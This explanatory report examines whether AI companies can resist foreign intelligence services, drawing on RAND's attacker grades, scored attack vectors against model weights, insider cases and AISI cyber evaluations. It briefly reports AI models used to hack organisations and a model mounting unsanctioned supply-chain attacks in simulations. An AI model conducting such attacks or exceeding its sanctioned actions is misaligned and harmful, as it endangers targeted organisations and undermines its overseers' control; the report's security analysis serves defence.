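# Intelligence services as a threat to AI developers, and whether company teams can withstand them

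## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known in the West, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. RAND, an American research institute, used "frontier" in a 2024 report for any model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones at the time of its development. Foreign governments have reasons to want this technology, to damage it or to use it in secret, and they can direct an intelligence service against the companies. An intelligence service is a state body that collects secrets and acts covertly, using technical means and human agents. People in AI policy often argue that the companies cannot keep such a service out.

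It usually runs like this. Governments can already break into almost any phone, although phone makers have spent years hardening their products. An AI company is a larger and messier target than a phone, and what it holds is worth far more. Its trust-and-safety team, the staff who detect and stop abuse of the product by its users, cannot hold off a foreign spy agency. Set out as premises:

1. Capable states want what AI developers hold.
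2. Frontier AI is harder to secure than a mobile phone, and states already break into phones.
3. A breach of an AI developer would do more damage than a breach of a phone.
4. Company teams cannot match an intelligence service.

Therefore nobody should rely on developers to protect these systems alone.

The conclusion would fail if states had no interest in AI companies, or if company teams could keep them out. The phone comparison matters less than its prominence suggests, because an AI developer could be easier to secure than a phone and still be breached by a state that breaks into phones. The size of the potential damage matters because it determines both how serious a failure would be and how much a state would spend to cause one.

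The least disputed part of the claim is that states break into phones. The tools are often for sale, so a state that breaks into a phone may have bought its tool rather than built it. According to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*, private spyware vendors topped Google's 2025 list of groups exploiting zero-days (software flaws that are unknown to the maker and have no fix yet), ahead of states such as China.

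### Where the argument comes from

The main parts of the claim were in print by the middle of 2024, so they are old by the standards of this field. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim (2022) had already written that securing an AI project against ordinary cybercriminals was difficult but not extraordinarily so. They treated state attackers as a different matter.

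Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, discussed an iPhone exploit in a February 2024 talk, published in writing as Ladish (2024), *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The exploit came from NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells hacking software to governments. It was a zero-click attack, meaning that it took over the device without any action by the user. The iPhone received a message, and a flaw in the code that processed it gave the attacker access to the microphone, camera and browsing history. Ladish used the case to illustrate how advanced attackers' techniques had become. Elsewhere in the talk, he said that complexity makes an AI company hard to defend. Together, the two passages come close to the modern claim that AI is harder to secure than a phone, though Ladish did not rank one against the other.

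The most quoted line came a month later, when Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was arguing online with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, about whether AI companies should keep their research closed. Andreessen wrote that American labs were the "security equivalent of swiss cheese". He said a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB dongles into laptops, and he assumed that China already received nightly downloads of everything. He concluded that OpenAI must be nationalized, but Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reported his clarification that he was ridiculing closed development and did not want the government to intervene. In a conversation excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (2024), he gave his real remedy, which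 was to make the code public and build it so that secrecy does not matter, because software companies are so easy to penetrate. Two years later, his firm's *Ben Horowitz* (a16z, 2026) said the idea that AI companies could keep secrets "was always a delusion" and again concluded that America should favour open models.

The remark is therefore very weak evidence. Andreessen stated it as an assumption in a polemic, where he was arguing for the opposite of the policy that most people now cite him to support.

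Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in June 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He claims that too many smart people underrate espionage, and lists what states or lesser attackers have managed to do: hack any iPhone or Mac they want with a zero-click attack, given only a phone number; infiltrate an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection; alter Google source code; put malicious updates into widely used software; and steal 22 million security clearance files from the US government. In his account, the labs gave thousands of people access to the most important secrets, did almost no background checks, and had the security of a startup. He predicts that once governments grasp what advanced AI means, it will become every intelligence agency's top priority, and the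 labs will face efforts far beyond ordinary industrial espionage. He concludes that only government help could make the labs safe.

The argument is strongest on what states can do, where the list draws on many separate episodes. Its account of the labs relies on what Aschenbrenner had seen and heard, on "rumors flying around SF", and on Andreessen's remark, which he quotes at length without mentioning that Andreessen was making fun of secrecy. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had heard similar things. It told The Washington Times (2024) in the same month that it had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere and had found security assessments "totally untethered to reality". To protect its sources, it would not name which lab had which problem, so no outsider could check the finding. Aschenbrenner also warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China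 within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Andreessen mentions trust-and-safety teams. Aschenbrenner argues that private companies in general lack the expertise to deal with state attackers. The version that pits a trust-and-safety team against a spy agency seems to have no clear author, and it changes the argument more than it may appear to.

### What a developer holds, and what a state might do

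The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the asset that gets the most attention. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model if they have the necessary hardware and software. The developer's safeguards offer little protection after that. Ladish told Filan, in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that in 2023 his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a model with public weights, for a couple of hundred dollars.

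Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how used to build a model. They are held in code, documents and people's heads, which makes them harder to secure than a file. In 2024, Aschenbrenner considered them a more urgent worry than weights, because someone who stole the methods could build the next model, while the stolen weights of GPT-4 would provide only one ageing model.

A developer builds its models and runs them for customers on its training and serving systems. Ladish lists these as developers' own computers, email and chat, shared documents, servers that collect and process training data, code repositories, the interfaces through which customers reach the model, and software libraries that outsiders maintain. A developer also holds user data, including whatever customers type or upload. The service it runs is worth having even for someone who never gets access to the weights.

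A state could do four things with all this.

An intelligence service could steal an AI developer's secrets. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while he was building AI companies in China. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* recounts that a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding was an insider, meaning a person who has legitimate access and misuses it.

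An intelligence service could sabotage an AI developer by corrupting training data or code, wrecking a training run, or planting a hidden flaw in a finished model. A famous precedent from outside AI is Stuxnet, malicious software that reached centrifuges deep inside a mountain. Lahav and Nevo cite it in *The AI Security Landscape* to show what a determined state can reach.

An intelligence service could use a developer's model covertly, as a customer under a false name. According to Risky Business' *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which it believes a Chinese state-sponsored group used its model Claude to carry out break-ins against "roughly thirty" targets, including technology companies and financial institutions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) also lists suspected state-sponsored groups among the Claude users whose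 operations the company disrupted over the previous six months.

An intelligence service inside a developer's systems might also read what customers confide to a chatbot, or study employees in order to recruit or threaten them. Much of the information it would need about employees has already been stolen. The Cipher Brief cites the breach of the credit bureau Equifax, which exposed the financial histories of some 145 million Americans. Combined with other stolen files, such data shows who is in debt and who is open to pressure.

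Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, falls between theft and covert use. The copier takes something of value without entering the developer's network. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government directed them. On that description the six are state-linked actors, which here means companies, contractors or people who work for a state, or with its knowledge, without belonging to its intelligence service. The advisory is good evidence that Chinese firms want what American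 developers have, but it supports the premise about states only indirectly.

### Three jobs that the argument merges

The term "trust and safety" is confusing in this field because "safety" already has another meaning. A July 2026 draft on Eric Rescorla's site Educated Guesswork uses "safety" for AI systems that misbehave with no adversary present and "security" for problems that an adversary causes. A trust-and-safety team routinely deals with adversaries, but only those who act as users.

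This kind of team works from data on accounts and what they do. OpenAI describes a dedicated intelligence and investigations team of this kind. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had run about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic detected this activity through correlated internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces unlike those of normal customers.

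A company's corporate security department protects its networks, buildings, secrets and employees, and monitors laptops, logins and doors. Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and disrupting foreign intelligence services' operations. Its practitioners start with the adversary, and try to work out whom a service might want to recruit, what it already knows about those people, and whether a series of seemingly harmless events is part of an operation. Companies can do some of this work, but much of it depends on secret information and legal powers that only governments have.

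Ding's case shows how the jobs of trust and safety, corporate security and counterintelligence differ. According to the indictment, which Situational Awareness quotes, he pasted text from Google's source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF and uploaded them from Google's own network. A trust-and-safety team would have seen nothing, because the copying involved no misuse of a user account. Corporate security had a chance to see it, but his method helped him avoid immediate detection. A counterintelligence officer would ask about a business like the one he had in China, which Aschenbrenner believes gave him away.

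It is true but uninformative to say that a trust-and-safety team cannot stop a spy agency from stealing weights, because preventing such theft was never its job. The premise becomes worth testing once it also covers the corporate security team and whatever counterintelligence a company can do itself or get from its government. The trust-and-safety team is, however, the first line of defence against covert use, and governments rely on it. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* describes how the US government, after briefly restricting access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, went back to letting each company decide which customers are a national security risk. Company staff now have to make that counterintelligence judgement.

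### What it would take to "match" a state

The verb in the fourth premise has two meanings, and the argument tends to slide between them.

One meaning is equal resources, and on that reading the premise is plainly true. Lahav and Nevo report an estimate from interviewees with intelligence backgrounds that the Chinese state directly employs more than 100,000 attackers. The figure is hard to verify, but even a tenth of it would far exceed Anthropic's security team, which by Ladish's account had grown from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people in early 2024.

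The other meaning is enough defence to make an operation fail or cost too much. A company can manage that with far fewer people than its attacker has. Roughly, an operation is worth mounting when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the prize is worth to the state, and *C* is the cost, including the risk of exposure. Defenders work on *p* and *C*. Here Ladish is more careful than many who repeat the argument. Advanced states can compromise almost any target, he says, but at a price, so they have to choose. Each use of a zero-day risks discovery, after which the maker fixes the flaw and the attacker must spend millions on another.

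Phones illustrate state power, but they also show that a company can make attacks harder without outnumbering the world's intelligence services. Apple's defences, which include a restrictive setting called Lockdown Mode, have made attacks hard enough that NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits at once and rotated through them as fixes arrived, as the Atlantic Council notes. Most phone owners are safe from such tools because attacking them is not worth the expense.

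An AI developer cannot count on the same protection, because attackers stand to gain so much more. The cost of an attack is also changing. Google has reported the first case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, and the Atlantic Council expects such flaws to become cheaper and quicker to find. How much defence is enough therefore depends on what attackers could gain and what an attack would cost them. In Ladish's example, quite good security might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list of targets, but it would fail the company at the top. RAND's five grades of attacker rest on a similar idea.

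Aschenbrenner is alarmed, but his conclusion is milder than the slogan derived from it. He argues that private companies could probably learn to resist the ordinary economic espionage of 2024, but could not, without government help, resist a state that made stealing their models its top priority. He points to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could reveal everything the business depends on. The comparison is a little generous, since those firms mainly fear competitors and nobody has shown that a major intelligence service made them its first priority.

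## What an intelligence service can bring to an attack

A large criminal gang can hire skilled hackers, find its own zero-days and spend months inside a victim's network. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* puts the budget of such a gang at up to $1 million for one operation, and that of a leading intelligence service at up to $10 million for a routine one. The larger budget is an advantage, but a rich enough gang could match it. The gang could not buy most of a state's other advantages, because they come from being a government.

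An intelligence service can prepare an attack for years and count undetected access as a success, whereas criminals mostly want to be paid. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, gives an example in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A group hid a backdoor in software updates from the company SolarWinds. The backdoor reached 18,000 organisations, and the group chose more than 200 of them and directed every intrusion by hand. The group had access for about 14 months before anyone caught it.

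States also hold many zero-days. Three layers of defence may well stop an attacker who has one or two, but an attacker with 50 or 100 probably has one for each layer. Nevo says a state can "cheat" to build up its stock. Chinese regulations require researchers and organisations with any presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which he says passes them to its own hackers. A capable service can also break into the channels researchers use to warn software makers, and learn of new flaws before a fix exists.

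An intelligence service may know things that public researchers don't. Differential cryptanalysis, a method that broke the vast majority of existing encryption systems, became public in the late 1980s. IBM later revealed that it had known of the method since about the mid-1970s and had discussed it with the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. This example is better evidence of how long such a lead can stay hidden than of how large the lead is today, because public research on encryption has grown a great deal in the half-century since.

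RAND describes a routine state operation as using hackers alongside people who recruit human agents and people who carry out physical operations. An intelligence service can also tap communications networks or tamper with equipment and software before they reach the victim, and its own country will not prosecute its officers for this. At home, it can also use the law to compel firms and citizens to cooperate. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that steals from abroad, and RAND warns that developers will have a much harder time in countries whose services use state power against domestic targets.

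These standing resources make each new attack cheap. A gang might have to spend $500,000 on a way into the Chrome browser. A service that already owns such a tool can use it many times, so RAND cautions against treating the market price as the cost of a state's attack. Ladish warns that each use puts a zero-day at risk, but the service loses the tool only if somebody notices.

### Five grades of attacker and five levels of defence

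RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), which is what they can put into a single operation. Each OC grade has a security level (SL) with the same number, which is the defence meant to withstand attackers of that grade.

| Grade | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
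| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with knowledge years ahead of the public | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

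The category titles are only illustrations and the definitions take precedence, so a poorly funded state service could fall into OC3. Insiders have far less money and skill than criminal gangs, but they are also in OC3 because they start with access that a gang has to work for, and defending against them costs about as much.

OC4 and OC5 operations often come from the same few states, which give them different priority. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That is plausible, since documents reported by The Washington Post showed that American spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. OC5 covers the handful of operations that matter most to such a state. Nevo compares the two grades to a country's army and its special forces. Whether a company can withstand a given state therefore depends on how much priority that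 state gives the operation. A developer that faces OC4 operations this year could face an OC5 operation next year simply because its models have become more valuable.

The definitions of the security levels become more cautious at the top. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. Because SL4 promises to stop only "most" operations, some could still succeed when a state can run a hundred a year. RAND lists measures for each level as a rough benchmark and says that the list should not serve as a standard. RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same attacker grades to code, documents and know-how, and sets out 44 kinds of attack and five security levels of its own.

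### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors against model weights, in nine categories. For every grade of attacker, it scores each vector's chance of success from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), with each score covering 20 percentage points. The table gives RAND's scores for one or two vectors in each category.

| Category (number of methods) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
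|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Flaws in that system's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
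| AI-specific methods (5) | Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access (7) | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

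Two of the 38 methods each give the best OC3 attackers a better than 80% chance of success. For OC4 the count is nine, and for OC5 it is 20.

Criminal gangs do well at deceiving staff and finding individual zero-days, but states outperform them at slower and riskier methods. RAND scores OC3 attackers at 1 and OC5 attackers at 5 both for placing a candidate in a job at the target company and for evading physical access controls. It says that eight methods are likely infeasible below OC4, although nine fit that description in its table.

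The high scores make theft look more likely than it is. They give the chance of making progress towards the weights, and a theft usually takes several steps. If three necessary steps were independent and each had an 80% chance of success, all three would succeed only about half the time. RAND also assumes that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus any specific defence that a method targets. A frontier developer with a serious security team ought to be better defended.

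### How far the scores rest on judgement

The scores are expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people (the report's conclusion gives 31), of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and six were information security specialists in government. The interviewees suggested scores, debated them in workshops and commented on drafts, but most gave feedback on only a minority of the 38 methods, and some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND set aside claims that known cases contradicted. It therefore describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of the remaining opinion.

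The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers on human agents, physical access and supply chains varied widely. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers that matter most to the argument about AI companies. Opinions on what would stop those attackers ranged from the view that SL3 measures are enough against everyone to the view that no system would be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the evidence rules out the claim that standard industry practice is enough. He thinks the opposite extreme slightly overstates the danger, because states have failed to get some secrets they wanted.

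Secrecy makes it hard to check whether the top grades are too high or too low. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes, probably correctly, that estimates based on detected attacks will be too low. But RAND also included a small number of advanced methods because several experts vouched for them without public evidence, and outsiders can't tell whether those experts had good inside knowledge or were pessimistic because of their profession.

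At least one score may already be out of date. In 2024, RAND gave distillation a 2 for OC4 and marked it as a method that could change very rapidly. A 2 now looks low given the scale of the campaigns that American agencies alleged in 2026, although that scale does not show how much ability the copies gained.

### Fifty attempts at two per cent

RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", and its security levels follow from that. A measure against a particular method first appears at the level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Yet a score of 1 covers any chance up to 20%, and much smaller chances add up if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

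1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

or about 64%.

Nevo applies this calculation to insiders. If a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees and gives all of them full access to the weights, the chance of a leak is almost two-thirds. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence. With ten such employees, the chance would be 18%.

The calculation shows that small risks accumulate, but it is a poor forecast because real attempts are not independent. All 50 may depend on the same weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company has a hidden flaw, and each attempt has a 20% chance of working if the flaw exists and no chance if it doesn't. The average chance per attempt is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 50 drops from 64% to about 10%. Employees are not independent either, since they share managers, pay scales and grievances,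 and one foreign service may approach several of them.

Detection changes the odds as well. Suppose that the company notices one failed attempt in ten and then shuts the attacker out for good. The chance that an attempt fails without being noticed is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, so the attacker's overall chance is

0.02 × (1 + 0.882 + 0.882² + … + 0.882⁴⁹) ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. If nobody notices the failures, the attacker can learn from them and the odds move the other way. A chance that starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure gives about 90% over 50 attempts.

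These inputs are invented, but they show why a state's patience and stealth may matter more than the number of hackers it employs. The same 2% chance per attempt can lead to a 17% or a 90% chance of eventual success, depending on whether the defender notices failed attempts. Even detection may not stop a state from trying again. Police can sometimes stop a gang by arresting its members, but an intelligence service can start another operation with different people and tools.

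### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

RAND's grades measure capacity in people, time and money. AI systems can now do some of the work that used to require the people.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well frontier models can attack simulated networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. A month later, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts.

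AISI also tracks the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

The simulated networks are much easier targets than an AI developer. They are small and have no active defenders, and a model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alerts. The tests therefore do not measure whether a model can break in or stay hidden, and these abilities are a large part of what makes a state dangerous. AISI says its results do not show how the models would do against defended, real-world systems.

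A full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which completed half of the steps on average. RAND assumes an amateur has a budget of $1,000, which would pay for 11 such runs. AI also seems to be bringing some of the more demanding methods within amateurs' reach. RAND gave amateurs the lowest score for supply-chain attacks, but in September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mounted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

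The leaders of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning in June 2026. They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says "The timeline is not years, it is months." They add that AI lowers barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. The statement offers no data, and the agencies admit that the actions they recommend are not new. It is good evidence of what these governments believe, but AISI's tests are better evidence about the models.

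Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems. XBOW, a company that tests systems' security by attacking them, had ten experts evaluate Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. The second result should favour defenders, because a company has all of its own source code, which a foreign attacker usually lacks. The advantage disappears for open-source software, which anyone can read, and for code the attacker has already stolen. AISI has used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes on its own research platform. RAND scored such mistakes at 3 for every grade of attacker from OC3 upwards.

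Finding a flaw doesn't protect a machine until the fix is installed on it. An attacker can use the flaw as soon as they have a working method, which is why the Five Eyes agencies urge companies to install updates faster. But AI-assisted repair could also hurt the strongest states, because some of the flaws that defenders fix will be ones an intelligence service was saving. Fixing enough flaws would destroy part of a stock that took years to build.

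### Whether weaker states gain more than strong ones

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that computers have separated skill from ability, and that AI is widening the gap. He gives the example of "script kiddies", who used tools written by others to attack systems they did not understand. A state with few trained hackers could use AI in a similar way.

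Such a state can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so it does not need an American company to accept it as a customer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the open models it tested performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. A full-length run with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, though it got less far than the best models. AISI does not claim that open models will match the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its joint assessment with its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model, still trailed the leading American closed models.

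RAND's scores suggest that, against an average company, AI should help weak attackers most. The strongest attackers (OC5) already score 5 on all four methods of running unauthorised code, so they have little room to improve there, while amateurs score between 1 and 3.

A frontier developer is a harder target, and even the strongest states could get better at attacking one with good defences. They also have more capabilities to combine with AI. Schneier notes that the models do better in the hands of skilled attackers. A service that once had to steer some 200 intrusions by hand could probably run many more with AI doing the routine work. Seven of the nine methods that RAND's table puts beyond OC3 attackers involve people, buildings or hardware. A language model does not provide a small intelligence service with officers abroad, a tap on an internet cable or a domestic company that it can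 order to cooperate.

AISI's tests compare models, and neither the tests nor the Five Eyes statement measures what particular states gain from using the models. The models will most likely let more states carry out the hacking part of an OC4 operation against an AI developer, while full OC5 operations will probably remain limited to the few states that can already mount them.

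## Which states target AI developers, and what has been proved

Several governments have an intelligence service that could attack an AI developer and a reason to do so, but there is little proof that any of them has stolen from one. Most of what outsiders know about these services comes from operations against ministries, infrastructure and defence firms. The AI cases that have reached the courts mostly concern individuals with no proven connection to a state.

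### China

China has the clearest motive because its companies compete directly with American developers and US export controls limit the chips those companies can buy. Its main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security (MSS), often works through companies. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a technology firm in Wuhan as an MSS front that had given cover to several hacking operations, according to IBNS's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure* (2024). Because fronts make state operations look like private business, it is also easy to mistake private theft by a Chinese firm for a state operation.

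The Chinese government also recruits openly. Its talent plans offer funding to scientists and engineers who bring their skills to China. Applying to one does not prove that someone is a spy, but the funding gives engineers abroad an incentive to bring their employers' trade secrets too.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes Chinese theft of American intellectual property as a national strategy directed by party leaders. It also explains how an intelligence service could use a company's ordinary messages, shared drives and calendars to learn who makes decisions, which project is late and when executives travel. The method is plausible, but the authors are building a secure communications platform, and they give no case in which China used such material against an AI developer. They call the conviction of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, the closest analogy, but a judge has since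 overturned the espionage half of that conviction.

The most direct allegation against the Chinese state is Anthropic's claim that a state-sponsored group used Claude to break into other organisations. American agencies attributed the distillation campaigns to companies.

### Russia

Three Russian services matter here, including the FSB and the SVR. The FSB is the domestic security service, but it also spies abroad. In December 2023 the United States charged an FSB officer and a second man over cyberespionage against government agencies and defence firms in NATO countries, according to OODA Loop's *US, UK Announce Charges and Sanctions Against Two Russian Hackers* (2023). The US government attributes the SolarWinds campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

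The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, has done more to destroy systems. In the US Department of Justice's *Russian National Charged for Conspiring with Russian Military Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that GRU members and a young civilian used an American company's services to spread destructive malware to dozens of Ukrainian government bodies just before the 2022 invasion. Such an operation could harm an AI developer either as the target or as the company whose services the attackers use.

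Russian AI companies are well behind the frontier and short of chips, so stolen training methods would probably help Russia less than they would help China. Russian intelligence services have more obvious reasons to disrupt AI developers, use their models, or target companies that help Ukraine.

### North Korea and Iran

Hackers from the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, are best known for stealing cryptocurrency. North Korea also directs IT workers to seek remote jobs at Western companies. According to US prosecutors in a series of cases, a worker applies under a stolen or borrowed American identity, and an accomplice in the United States keeps the company's laptop at home so that the worker seems to log in from there. The wages go to the North Korean government, and some workers have stolen their employers' data and demanded money for it.

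Most of these workers probably want a salary more than secrets. Hiring one would still put an AI developer at risk, because the worker would have the access that comes with the job, and their government could ask them for secrets too. Remote hiring may also have made it easier to place someone in a job than RAND's scores suggest, at least for jobs with little access to the model weights.

Iran's main intelligence services are the Ministry of Intelligence and the intelligence arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Their hackers often pose as journalists, academics or recruiters, and exchange friendly messages for weeks before sending a link that steals a password. They mostly pursue dissidents and people who work on Middle East policy, so they would probably be interested in an AI company for its user data and what its models can do.

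In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had closed accounts used by hackers linked to North Korea, Iran, China and Russia. The links are the companies' own judgement, and the accounts involved covert use of AI services. No public case connects North Korea or Iran with the theft of a frontier developer's weights or training methods.

### Gulf states, allies and the developer's own government

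Saudi Arabia has paid an insider at an American technology company before. In 2022 a US court found a former Twitter employee guilty of spying for the kingdom, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. He had passed on private information about users connected with its critics. Chatbot companies hold more intimate material, so the same aim would give the kingdom reason to target an AI developer. The United Arab Emirates has hired former American intelligence staff to hack phones. It also has a lawful way to get information from an AI developer, because MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, has invested in OpenAI, and a large investor can ask for some of the information that a spy would have to steal.

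Friendly states could also target AI developers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the American and British services had secretly tapped the links between data centres owned by Google, an American company, and that the British had broken into the main telephone company in Belgium, an ally. A developer in London or Paris therefore has to count the NSA among the foreign services that could be interested in it, even though the British and French governments share intelligence with Washington.

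A developer's own government has the least need to break in. It can obtain records by legal order, sometimes with a ban on telling the customer, and it can decide what the company may sell. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives an example from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. No foreign service is known to have done anything comparable to a frontier developer. The restrictions were public and temporary, and they were not espionage, but they show that a security team can do little against legal pressure.

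Many of the people who now protect AI companies used to work for the US government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's board includes a former head of the NSA and that Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a man who was twice deputy director of the CIA. Their experience should help against foreign services, but it is less clear how much they would help a company that also wanted to keep American services out.

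### Six cases

The public cases support very different conclusions about state involvement, so each of the six AI and technology cases below gets one of four grades. The highest, *direction proved*, means that good public evidence, such as a court's finding, shows that a state ordered or ran the operation. The next, *benefit proved*, means that someone acted to help a state, or knew that the act would help one, even if no official was involved. The lower two are *alleged* and *none shown*. The Twitter case would get one of the top two grades, but none of the six cases does.

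| Case | What is established | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | A breach, known through a newspaper report | None shown |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Theft of trade secrets, proved in court | None shown; a judge found the evidence of intended state benefit insufficient |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | A hidden recorder; the charge is untested | None shown |
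| Igor D'iu, Palantir | An indictment; the charges are untested | Direction alleged |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | An admitted affair; no charges | Alleged; US officials disagree about the evidence |
| False applicants, Anthropic | The company's own statement | None shown |

### Linwei Ding and the missing state

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice, which prosecuted him, reports in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the company's custom chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the material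 he took. The pages count as algorithmic insights in a broad sense, because they covered how to build the machines that train a model.

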